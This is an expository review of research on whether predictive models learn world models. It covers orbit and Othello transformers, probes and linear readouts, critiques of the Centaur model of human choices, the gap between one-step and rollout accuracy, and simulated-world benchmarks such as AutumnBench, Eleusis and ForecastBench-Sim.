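One example is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" lead to position 2, and so does the single move "right", while "right, right" leads to position 3. A network that tracks position will give the first two sequences the same answer in every dataset. It will give the third a different answer in about half of the datasets, since two coin flips differ half the time. The probe measures which inputs the network treats as equivalent, not whether its answers are correct.

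For orbits, the state consists of six numbers: the relative position and velocity, and the two masses. The made-up answers are randomly weighted sums of these numbers. Because the answers are no longer yes or no, Vafa and colleagues measured the distance between the transformer's predictions for two inputs and compared it with the distance between the predictions of an "oracle" that learned from the true state. The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

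One weakness of the probe is that fine-tuning changes the network under study. According to *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), fine-tuning can erase information about speed and radius that the network held beforehand. The paper proposes instead leaving the network unchanged and fitting a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to a physical quantity.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tests such readouts on transformers of about the same size, trained on 100,000 simulated orbits. One design change, a component that works from the distances and relative motion between bodies, reduced the squared position error by 69%. But the error of the acceleration readout stayed at 0.99, where 1 is the error from predicting no acceleration. The models weren't fine-tuned, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain that result.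 This evidence isn't conclusive either, because a linear readout can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. But the two methods have different weaknesses, and both indicate that orbit forecasts can be accurate, or improve a great deal, without a usable account of the forces.

### Othello: legal moves and full boards

The probe's results also suggest what a network learns instead of the full state. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's tiles. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on transcripts of 20 million games, which list the moves but not the board. The transformer's first choice for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe, it scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer with no Othello training.

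Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. All five types of network showed this gap. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. Many of the resulting boards had tiles in the wrong color but allowed the same moves as the true board, which is good enough for predicting the next move.

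There is evidence that these networks represent more of the board than the legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which player had more tiles, the Othello-trained version was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Othello training clearly helped on this task, although the probe scores alone would suggest that it had been useless. In a separate Othello network, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear readout identified the contents of squares with 99% accuracy if it labeled tiles "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. A record of who played where and when predicts part of the board without tracking flips, but the readout also recovered 92% of what the flips add to that record.

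Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, reconcile the two findings. Their network was less accurate at representing squares that don't affect the legal next moves, but still better than chance. These squares get no direct training signal from the next move, as the relevant squares do, but they get a weaker, indirect one, partly because a square that doesn't matter now may matter ten moves later, when the network can reuse what it computed earlier. A long series of forecasts therefore rewards more knowledge of the board than any single forecast does, though unevenly.

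Three of the same researchers had found a similar gap in city navigation. In a 2024 paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of its turns with other legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. For a network trained on random wandering, 97% of routes were valid even with half of the turns replaced. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes still contained streets running in impossible directions.

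They also prove that in a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a network that predicts exactly the right set of possible next steps after every possible history must have recovered the whole system. But a network can be almost right about the next step without being almost right about the system. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, its moves are still legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, it also has the best possible log score until the first column fills up, late in the game.

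An AI agent can also succeed at a task without an accurate world model. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, agents learned to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, from camera images. Some controlled the machines well even though their internal predictions of the machine's motion were badly wrong after a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one agent that had learned directly from reward and made it plan with its predictions alone, its performance on the pendulum collapsed.

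### The reply: two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure partly to the bins. A network that receives coordinates as bin numbers treats them like words. Before training, bin 3,500 is no more closely connected to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so the network must learn from the data which bins are neighbors. Liu and colleagues found that the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this only roughly. A linear readout of each bin's location had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents locations this inaccurately can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

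Liu and colleagues made three changes, using simpler data with one planet and a star whose pull was always the same. First, they gave the network raw coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to small errors that build up in rollouts. Second, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with an imperfect history. With a suitable amount of noise, raw coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

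Neither change was enough to produce Newton's law. The third was to limit how many past positions the network could see, its "context". They used linear readouts to look for two sets of quantities inside the network, the force on the planet and the size and shape of its ellipse:

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for ellipse parameters | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
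| Error in predicted positions | higher | lower |

A little arithmetic explains why two positions lead to forces. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. In one time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, the next step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 0.04 toward the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions can easily work out the straight line, so most of what it still has to learn is the acceleration, which is equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit a curve to the past positions and extend it.

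The last row of the table shows a problem with detecting world models by scoring forecasts. The ellipse-fitting network predicts better than the network that computes forces, so a commit-then-reveal test on these orbits would rank it higher. A researcher who didn't know Newton's law and chose the context length by forecasting score would pick 100 and never see the Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues chose 2 because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions.

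Liu and colleagues measured errors in rollouts, and the gap between the two networks may be smaller for one-step predictions. The force-based network also received only one-fiftieth as many positions as the other. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to noise, which the formula above makes plausible. If each position has an independent random error of typical size *s*, then "2 × current − previous" has an error of about 2.2*s*, while a curve through 100 positions averages most of the error away. An astronomer who used Newton's law could average over 100 positions too. The force-based network did worse because of its short memory, which also made it compute forces.

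### Are Kepler's ellipses a world model?

There is a good case that the score ranked the networks correctly, because an ellipse is a world model too. The network has to infer the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, which are not in the data. These can be used to work out things the network was not trained to predict, such as how close the planet will come to the star. And as long as the star's pull is known and nothing disturbs the orbit, the Keplerian and Newtonian descriptions contain the same information. The ellipse and the planet's place and direction on it determine the planet's velocity and the force on it, and the planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse. Possibly for this reason, each network's readout for the other's quantities still reached about 0.9, so the networks labelled "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" differ only in degree.

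Kepler's quantities may even be more useful than Newton's for predicting undisturbed orbits. Christou and colleagues trained some of their networks to output a physical quantity as well as the positions. Adding angular momentum, which stays constant and so explains Kepler's rule that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, reduced the average squared position error from 1.08 to 0.14. Adding force increased it to 4.88, though the three training runs differed so much that the increase could be due to chance.

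Vafa and colleagues object that Kepler's ellipses could predict orbits but could not explain them or be applied to new problems. Liu and colleagues agree that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. They expect a network that has found the force law to do better on cases unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

The objection is right about explanation, but its standard is stricter than the word "model" usually implies. Ellipses are a good model of one planet orbiting one star. They don't describe what would change the orbit, so they can't predict the effect of a passing star. Whether the long-context network "has a world model" therefore depends on which questions it is supposed to answer. A test with only undisturbed orbits includes no cases where predictions from Kepler's laws and Newton's laws would differ.

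### Forecasts that would separate Kepler from Newton

An easy test of Liu and colleagues' two networks would be to give the planet a sudden push. Neither network could predict the push, so both would get the next position wrong. By the following forecast, both positions in the force-based network's short context would lie on the new path, so it should be accurate again. The other network's context would still contain 98 positions from the old ellipse and only two from the new one. Unless it had learned to discount old positions, it would take much longer to recover, and the sequence of scores would show how long.

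A change in the force itself is a harder test, and the network with the Newtonian label might fail it too. Even if the force can be read from inside the network, the network may not be able to adjust it. Suppose the star's pull doubles while the planet is on the circular orbit described above. The planet should fall to a third of its former distance from the star in about six time steps. A forecaster that continued the old circle would miss by 0.02 on the first step and 0.08 on the second. One that applied the old force to the two latest positions would miss by 0.02 and then 0.04. It would keep missing, because two positions determine the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull. A network with a longer context could in principle detect the stronger pull from the way the path bends.

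A subtler change, such as gravity weakening with distance to the power 2.1 instead of 2, would hardly show up in one-step forecasts of a nearly circular orbit. But the orbit's closest point to the star would move forward by about 19 degrees on every revolution, so an ellipse with a fixed orientation would soon stop matching the orbit. To catch this, an examiner would have to ask for committed forecasts a full revolution or more ahead.

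In the fairest version of these tests, the forecaster is told about the new law and must make predictions before seeing any outcomes under it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, using three bodies instead of a planet and a star. Their networks received the strength of gravity as an input and learned one-step prediction from cases in which gravity attracts. The researchers then made the strength negative, so that the bodies should repel one another. One network could use the strength in any way that fitted the training data, and its predictions stayed closer to attractive motion than to repulsive motion at every setting. Another was designed to multiply the learned force by the strength, and it followed the new law every time. That design guarantees that reversing the sign of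 the strength reverses the force, so the second network's success is not surprising. But the unrestricted network shows that a system can learn to predict under one law without learning what the law's main parameter does.

An examiner who included cases where the force changes would also have to report them separately. Suppose a test has 990 ordinary steps and 10 steps after a change in the force. An ellipse-fitter misses by 0.010 on each ordinary step and 0.10 on each changed one, for a total of 10.9. A forecaster that models the change misses by 0.012 and 0.02, for a total of 12.1. The ellipse-fitter has the lower total error, although its errors are five times as large on the only steps that test whether it models forces correctly.

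## Centaur: predicting human choices one trial at a time

Researchers who test a network on planetary orbits can check it against Newton's law, but psychologists have no such law for a person's choices, so they rely more heavily on how well a model predicts. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what a participant in a psychology experiment will do next. It predicts better than nearly all of the specialized models it was compared with. Its critics suspect that much of this success comes from picking up on participants' habits rather than from any grasp of the tasks.

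### Data, training and score

Binz and colleagues gathered data from 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session in plain English. Each transcript gives the instructions and then describes, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and, in many experiments, what they won. The dataset, called Psych-101, includes gambling, memory, categorization and planning tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these transcripts. Training scored the model only on its predictions of the participants' responses.

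The measure is the log score, averaged over all *T* choices:

score = −(1/*T*) × the sum over *t* of log P(choice *t* | instructions, trials 1 to *t* − 1, what is shown on trial *t*)

This is a commit-then-reveal test on old records. On the 10% of participants whom Binz and colleagues kept out of training, Centaur's average score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for the specialized models. Lower is better, and a coin flip between two keys would score 0.69. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a 64% probability to the participant's actual choice, compared with 57% for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

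The comparison somewhat favors Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each specialized model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit these models to each person. Centaur also has one set of parameters, but its input includes the whole session so far, so by trial 100 its predictions may reflect that a participant rarely switches options.

Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. On a familiar planning task with a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, it scored 0.51 and the specialized model scored 0.61. On a gambling task with three options, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialized model 0.98, where random guessing would score 1.10. However, the specialized model used parameters fitted to a task with two options, so its poor result mainly shows that those parameters don't transfer.

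### Predicting a participant and acting as one

Binz and colleagues suggested using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. That requires it to generate a whole session, with its own earlier choices as the history. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks, both at predicting people's choices one trial at a time and at generating whole sessions. They compared it with Llama and with specialized models of each task.

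| Task | Centaur predicting the next choice | Centaur acting as the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal: the better of two options becomes the worse one after trial 50 | better than Llama | weak reversal; in some runs it never switches |
| Horizon: the participant has either one or six free choices between two options | about as good as the specialized model | little sign that the number of choices matters, as it does for people |
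| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test: the participant must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning | worse than the specialized model | many more errors than people make |

Centaur's training data included the horizon task and a close relative of the reversal task, but not the card-sorting test. Centaur predicted choices in the reversal task more accurately than Llama did, but Llama reversed more convincingly when it acted as the participant, so ranking the two models by their one-step scores would have put the worse simulator first.

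The reversal result is limited because the choices came from a simulated learner, not from people. The learner followed the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model in which each option has a value that moves part of the way toward every reward it yields. With the settings Namazova and colleagues used, an option valued at 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a reward of 1. If the other option is still at 0.5, the learner then picks the first one 65% of the time. Centaur failed to reproduce the learner's behavior, which isn't quite the same as failing to reproduce a person's, although people also reverse within several trials. The other two tasks used human data, but the prediction scores for the horizon task come from only six participants.

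### How habits carry a one-step score

Namazova and colleagues also included a crude model that repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability. It shows that a model can predict well and still behave nothing like a participant.

Suppose a participant in the reversal task chooses option 1 for 54 trials, notices the reversal, and chooses option 2 for the other 46. The participant repeats the previous choice on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 98/99 gets an average log score of 0.06, far better than the coin flip's 0.69, and takes a large penalty only on the trial where the participant switches. But when the same model generates the choices, it switches at random about once every 99 trials, regardless of the rewards.

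The model predicts well because the examiner corrects it after each trial. Once the examiner reveals that the participant chose option 2 on trial 55, the model predicts option 2 for trial 56. The model only copies what the participant has learned. Earlier choices can therefore help a forecaster both because people have habits, such as sticking with a key, and because past choices reflect the rewards people have been responding to.

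Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, measured the second effect with simulated players who chose among four options with drifting payoffs. In one condition the players had no habits. They chose at random on 10% of trials and otherwise chose the option with the highest learned value. Xie fine-tuned one copy of Centaur's underlying language model on the full records and another on records without the rewards. The first scored 0.392 and the second 0.475, where lower is better and random guessing would score 1.386. The copy trained without rewards kept about 92% of the improvement over guessing, although rewards were the only thing that guided these players.

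The second copy beat four simple rules based on past choices, so it wasn't simply repeating the last choice. One of the rules used the overall chance of repeating, and another used how often players chose each option. Xie doesn't claim to know whether the copy inferred the missing rewards from the choices or found some other regularity.

Xie then gave the first copy the right choices but another player's rewards. Its score worsened from 0.392 to 0.586. With the same wrong rewards, the score of the rule that had produced the choices worsened from 0.356 to 2.423. The language model had nearly matched the rule's score with the right rewards, but it depended on rewards much less. A psychologist who studied the language model in place of the players would wrongly conclude that rewards hardly mattered to the players.

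### Removing the instructions

Several critics have tested Centaur by removing parts of its input. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat the specialized models when the prompt described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than expected when they removed the choice history. They suggest that it learned a shortcut based on the sequence of choices.

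Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three changes:

- With the instructions deleted, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text said, it again beat them on all four.
- With everything deleted except the participant's choices, it beat them on two.

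Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The "J" test is weak evidence, because they changed the prompt but not the behavior that Centaur had to predict. The participants had read the original instructions, and their records showed them pressing other keys as well. A sensible human forecaster would soon notice that the participant was ignoring the new instruction and would ignore it too. The choices-only test is stronger evidence, since in two tasks it left Centaur with only a list of key presses and Centaur still beat the competing models. But all three changes made Centaur's predictions worse on every task, so it did use the rest of the prompt.

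Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much broader test, with 27 experiments and eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

| What the prompt contained | Share of the advantage that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
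| Choices, with vague placeholders such as "some points" for what participants saw and won | −12% |
| Choices and a minimal instruction only | −26% |

Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history alone cannot explain the models' success. They confirm that it explains much of it in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu studied, but not in most others. This makes sense because in many experiments each trial presents a new gamble or a new shape, and earlier key presses contain little information about how someone will respond to it.

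The models with negative percentages did worse than a model with no useful information, which would give every option an equal chance and score 0%. They were making confident mistakes on prompts unlike any in their training, so the test combines the effect of missing information with the effect of an unfamiliar format. Xie separated the two effects by training a new model on the reduced records, and found that the choices alone were very informative. But that experiment used a single simulated task of the kind where history should help most, so it doesn't overturn Oh and Gobet's result for the other experiments.

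### What Centaur's authors offer in reply

Binz and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms. They call having a model generate whole sessions "a much stronger test" than predicting the next choice, and they report three such tests. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, and both explored uncertain options to a similar extent. In a planning task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, others work out which first move leads to which place, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range. In the third test, participants predicted the moves of either a human or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted the human player's moves much more accurately (64% correct) than the artificial player's (35%), as did the people in the original study.

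The results for the horizon task are hard to reconcile with those of Namazova and colleagues. This may partly be because the two groups measured different things. A simulated participant who chooses well on 75% of trials throughout could earn about as much as one who improves from 65% to 85%, but only the second improves as people do. This difference in measures doesn't explain why one group found human-like exploration and the other found almost no effect of the number of choices left, an effect psychologists use as a sign of exploration.

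The magic-carpet experiment comes closest in the paper to answering the question about instructions. Unlike the critics' tests, it used people who had read the altered text, and Centaur predicted their choices well. This shows that Centaur can handle new wording. But the new story left the task unchanged, so the result doesn't show that Centaur would predict different behavior if the instructions called for it.

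Other critics object to treating prediction as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, and notes that its creators toned down their claims between the first draft and publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) adds that other language models with no special training on the planning task came close to Centaur's fit when given a description of how the task works.

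Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and give an example of how the model might help. In an experiment where people chose between two products using expert ratings, another language model generated the hypothesis that people counted positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. A formal version of this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the strategy had not, saw that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority, and revised the strategy to weigh both. The revised version scored 71.7 and is simple enough to read. In this use, Centaur only has to show how much of the behavior is predictable, and a person supplies the explanation.

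Oh and Gobet recommend the same use, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Their eight models scored almost the same on those experiments, between 0.51 and 0.54, but ranged from 0.79 to 1.03 on 18 experiments from outside the training data.

### Why one-step accuracy may not survive a rollout

A model that generates a whole session is performing a rollout. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, study the gap between one-step prediction and rollout in systems simple enough to solve exactly. One is an autoregression, a series in which each value depends on the one before:

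*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*x*ₜ + a random shock

The shocks average zero and have a variance of 1 (0.998 in the researchers' sample). The best one-step forecast is 0.9*x*ₜ, and its mean squared error is the variance of one shock, 0.998. The best two-step forecast is 0.9 × 0.9*x*ₜ, or 0.81*x*ₜ. Two shocks now separate the forecast from the outcome. The later one counts in full, while the earlier one has shrunk to 0.9 of its size, which multiplies its variance by 0.81. The expected error is therefore 0.998 × (1 + 0.81), or 1.81. Each further step adds another term:

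error after *K* steps = 0.998 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81ᴷ⁻¹) = 0.998 × (1 − 0.81ᴷ)/0.19

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured squared error | 0.998 | 1.813 | 3.007 | 4.298 | 5.100 |

The formula gives 5.07 for step sixteen, and the small difference from 5.10 is due to sampling chance. As forecasts reach further ahead, the error approaches 5.25, the error a forecaster would get by ignoring the current value and always predicting zero. A forecast sixteen steps ahead is barely better than that.

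None of this growth comes from a fault in the model, because the true coefficient of 0.9 gave the same error of 5.100 as the fitted coefficient of 0.9001. It would be badly wrong to quote 0.998 as the accuracy of a sixteen-step rollout, or to take 5.10 as a sign that the model had not learned the system. An examiner has to compare a rollout's error with that of the best possible rollout.

This series is a linear-Gaussian Markov system. In such a system, the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state plus normally distributed noise that does not depend on the past, and the forecaster can see the whole current state. A forecaster who knows the function and the variance of the noise, which are enough to predict one step, can also calculate the right forecast and its uncertainty for any number of steps.

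Outside this class, feeding a perfect one-step forecast back into the rule can give a wrong forecast for later steps. Suppose that each value is the square of the previous one plus a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the current value is 0. The best one-step forecast is 0, and feeding that back into the rule gives 0 again. But the actual next value will equal the shock, whose square averages 1, so the best two-step forecast is 1.

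The forecaster may also see only part of the state. In another of the paper's examples, a point moves around a circle and the forecaster sees only its horizontal position, with some noise. The forecaster can't tell from one position which way the point is moving. A network that used only the latest position had an error of 0.165 after one step and 2.27 after eight. A network that used the last eight positions had errors of 0.009 and 0.030. Both networks trained only on one-step prediction, so the second did better because it had enough history to work out the hidden part of the state.

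People's choices are not a linear-Gaussian system, and much of what affects them is hidden, such as a participant's current beliefs about the options. One-step probabilities could still be enough in principle. If they were exactly right after every possible history, then by the chain rule they would also give the right probabilities for every longer sequence. But Centaur's score covers only the histories that people actually produced. In a rollout, Centaur may soon reach a history that few people would produce, such as 30 choices in a row of an option that has stopped giving rewards, and its score is a poor guide to what it will do next.

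### Controls for a sequential score

A history-only baseline shows how much of a model's score could come from the earlier choices alone. The baseline should be a capable model trained only on those choices, because a rule that repeats the last choice is too easy to beat, and a full model with most of its prompt deleted may fail only because the prompt is unfamiliar. In Xie's experiment, the gap between the full model and this baseline was 0.083. Most of the full model's score is therefore no evidence that it uses rewards, though such a small gap doesn't prove that it ignores them.

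Altering the model's instructions is most informative when new participants receive the same altered instructions. An examiner could tell half the participants to win as many points as possible and the other half to win as few as possible, then score the model's forecasts of their first few choices, before the history reveals each participant's group. A model that doesn't use the instructions would make the same forecasts for both groups, so it could not be right about both.

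Forecasting several steps ahead prevents the model from copying each new choice as soon as it appears. In the reversal task, the examiner could give the model the participant's record up to trial 50 and have it continue the task many times with the same options. The share of runs in which it chooses option 2 on trial 60 is its committed forecast. For the repetition model described earlier, this share would be 9%. The participant has switched to option 2 by then, so the model's log score is 2.4, much worse than the coin flip's 0.69. Averaged over ten-step forecasts from every possible starting point in the session, however, the model would score 0.35 and still beat the coin flip. The examiner therefore needs to report the forecasts that span the switch separately, like the orbit steps after a change in the force.

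## Simulated worlds: AutumnBench, Eleusis and ForecastBench-Sim

A forecaster that only watches can learn which events usually follow others, but it may not learn what would happen if somebody acted differently. This is hard to test on real events, because we see the result of only one course of action. A simulator can produce the outcome on demand, then rerun the same situation with one thing changed.

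### AutumnBench: explore first, answer later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds whose rules the player has to discover. Each is a grid of colored cells, usually 16 by 16. Some imitate plant growth or the building of sandcastles, and others are games such as Nim. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. There are no points and no goal during this phase, and it lasts as long as the player likes. The player knows which type of question will follow, but not the question itself. There are three types:

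- In masked-frame prediction, the player steps through a recording in which part of the grid is hidden toward the end, and picks the hidden part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, the player acts in a copy of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and names the first frame that the old rules could not have produced.
- In planning, the player has to produce a target pattern in part of the grid, without resetting.

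Masked-frame prediction most resembles ordinary forecasting. To detect a change, the player must compare what it sees with what would have happened under the old rules. To plan, it must predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. Like the inductive bias probe for the orbit network, AutumnBench tests whether knowledge carries over to new questions, but it scores only the player's behavior and needs no retraining.

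Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models. The human score was 90.2%, and the best model, o3, scored 27.5%. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, later scored 39.9%.

| | Masked frame | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 20% | 56% | 40% |
| o3 | 28% | 22% | 33% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
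| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 20% | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| Random play | 17% | at least 16% | 40% | at least 24% |

The last row shows what a player could score with no understanding. A guess among six options is right 17% of the time. A program that acted at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 40% of the time, though the models probably took far fewer steps. The program also set off the rule change 80% of the time. The scoring formula gives nothing for naming a frame well before the change, but at least 0.2 for any frame after it. A random player that always named its last frame would therefore average at least 16% on change detection. Three of the six models did worse than that, presumably because they often reported a change before there was one.

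The human score also needs careful interpretation. Twenty people tried each problem, and Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of their scores because people recruited online vary in how hard they try. On a problem marked right or wrong, this gives full marks even if only five of the 20 people were right. If every participant had a 40% chance of solving each such problem, the human score on those problems would be about 95%. The models had one attempt each. People may still have been much better than the models, but the difference between 90.2% and 39.9% doesn't show by how much.

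### Waiting and resetting as experiments

Differences in how people and models explored are better evidence of a real gap. People spent about 12.5% of their varied actions on resets and about the same share on waiting, while every model spent less than 7% on both combined. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. Repeating a sequence with one change lets an experimenter isolate the effect of that change. The overlap between people's actions before and after a reset was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

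Waiting matters for a similar reason. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed arrow keys, saw a blue cell move, and wrote in its notes that "left" moved the cell right and every other key moved it left. Its notes from this phase include no attempt to wait. In the test recording, the cell moved while nobody pressed anything. The model had apparently mistaken motion that would have happened anyway for the effect of its key presses.

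People also triggered more of the worlds' rules than the models did, averaging 92.5% compared with 69% to 83%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered a larger share of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. This may be partly because some worlds are easier both to explore and to answer questions about.

These results are old for this field. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of colored-grid games that also come without instructions. Its agent, which used Claude Fable 5, won all 25 public games and needed fewer actions than the human baseline in each. Nobody has reported the agent's score on AutumnBench, but the games are similar enough that the gap there has probably narrowed a lot.

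### Eleusis: when to commit to a theory

Robert Abbott designed the card game Eleusis in the 1950s as a simulation of scientific discovery. One player invents a secret rule about which cards are allowed, such as "alternate between red and black", and the others try to work it out by playing cards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adapted the game into a single-player benchmark with 26 rules. On each of up to 30 turns, the model plays one of 12 cards in its hand and learns whether the rule allows it. The model also states its best theory of the rule and its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to submit the theory as an official guess.

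Each turn of delay costs one point, and each wrong guess costs two. A model whose theory has probability *p* of being right therefore gains from guessing now if:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 > 0, or *p* > 2/3

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 17.3 points per round, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. GPT 5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth. It guessed wrong about once in eight rounds and, once it had the right theory, waited an average of 4.6 turns before guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, by contrast, lost most of their points to wrong guesses.

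Most models were badly overconfident. When they stated 80% confidence, their theories were often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, a guess loses 1.4 points on average, whereas a well-calibrated model guessing at 80% confidence would gain 0.4. Most models rarely guessed when their stated confidence was below 80%, a stricter threshold than the formula requires, and this caution partly made up for their overconfidence. GPT 5.2 Pro was close to calibrated, so it didn't need the extra caution.

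An Eleusis player can seek out informative evidence by choosing which card to play, while a passive forecaster has to wait for it. In one game the rule was that ranks must come in pairs, and the accepted cards were 6♠, 6♦, 9♠, 9♦, 7♠, 7♦ and 9♠. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs but added that spades and diamonds must alternate, as they had so far by coincidence. This is overfitting of the kind that Hitchcock and Sober describe. Playing the nine of hearts or clubs next would have exposed the error, because the true rule allows either card and Haiku's theory forbids both. Hugging Face did not analyze how well the models chose such experiments, and no people took the test for comparison.

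Eleusis requires a stated rule because good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, scores predictions and explanations separately. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had by far the smallest prediction errors and also the best explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61. But among six weaker models, GPT-5.4 had the largest error and the best explanations, while gpt-oss-20b had the smallest error and the worst explanations. The error estimates are so uncertain that this reversal could be due to chance.

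To mark a guess, Hugging Face translates it into code and simulates 100 continuations of the game. The guess is accepted if it matches the secret rule on every card from then on. Suppose the rule is "same color as the previous card" and the first card was red. Only red cards can follow, so "red cards only" counts as correct. That seems fair to the player, but the two rules would have allowed different cards if the first card had been black. As under Dawid's prequential principle, the mark does not depend on paths the game did not take.

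### ForecastBench-Sim: predicting a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), by contrast, can score some forecasts about the other path. It is a companion to ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about real events. The simulated events come from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. Programs other than the forecaster play all the civilizations. The forecaster receives a report on the game at turn 60, with six maps and about 300 lines of tables and histories, and predicts what will happen later.

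In one report, the Komi civilization has 19 cities, while two of its four rivals hold no territory. A yes-or-no question asks whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and a matching numerical question asks how many it will have. The questions cover seven dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones come from only 11 games. One unexpected war could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once, so the results are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent questions.

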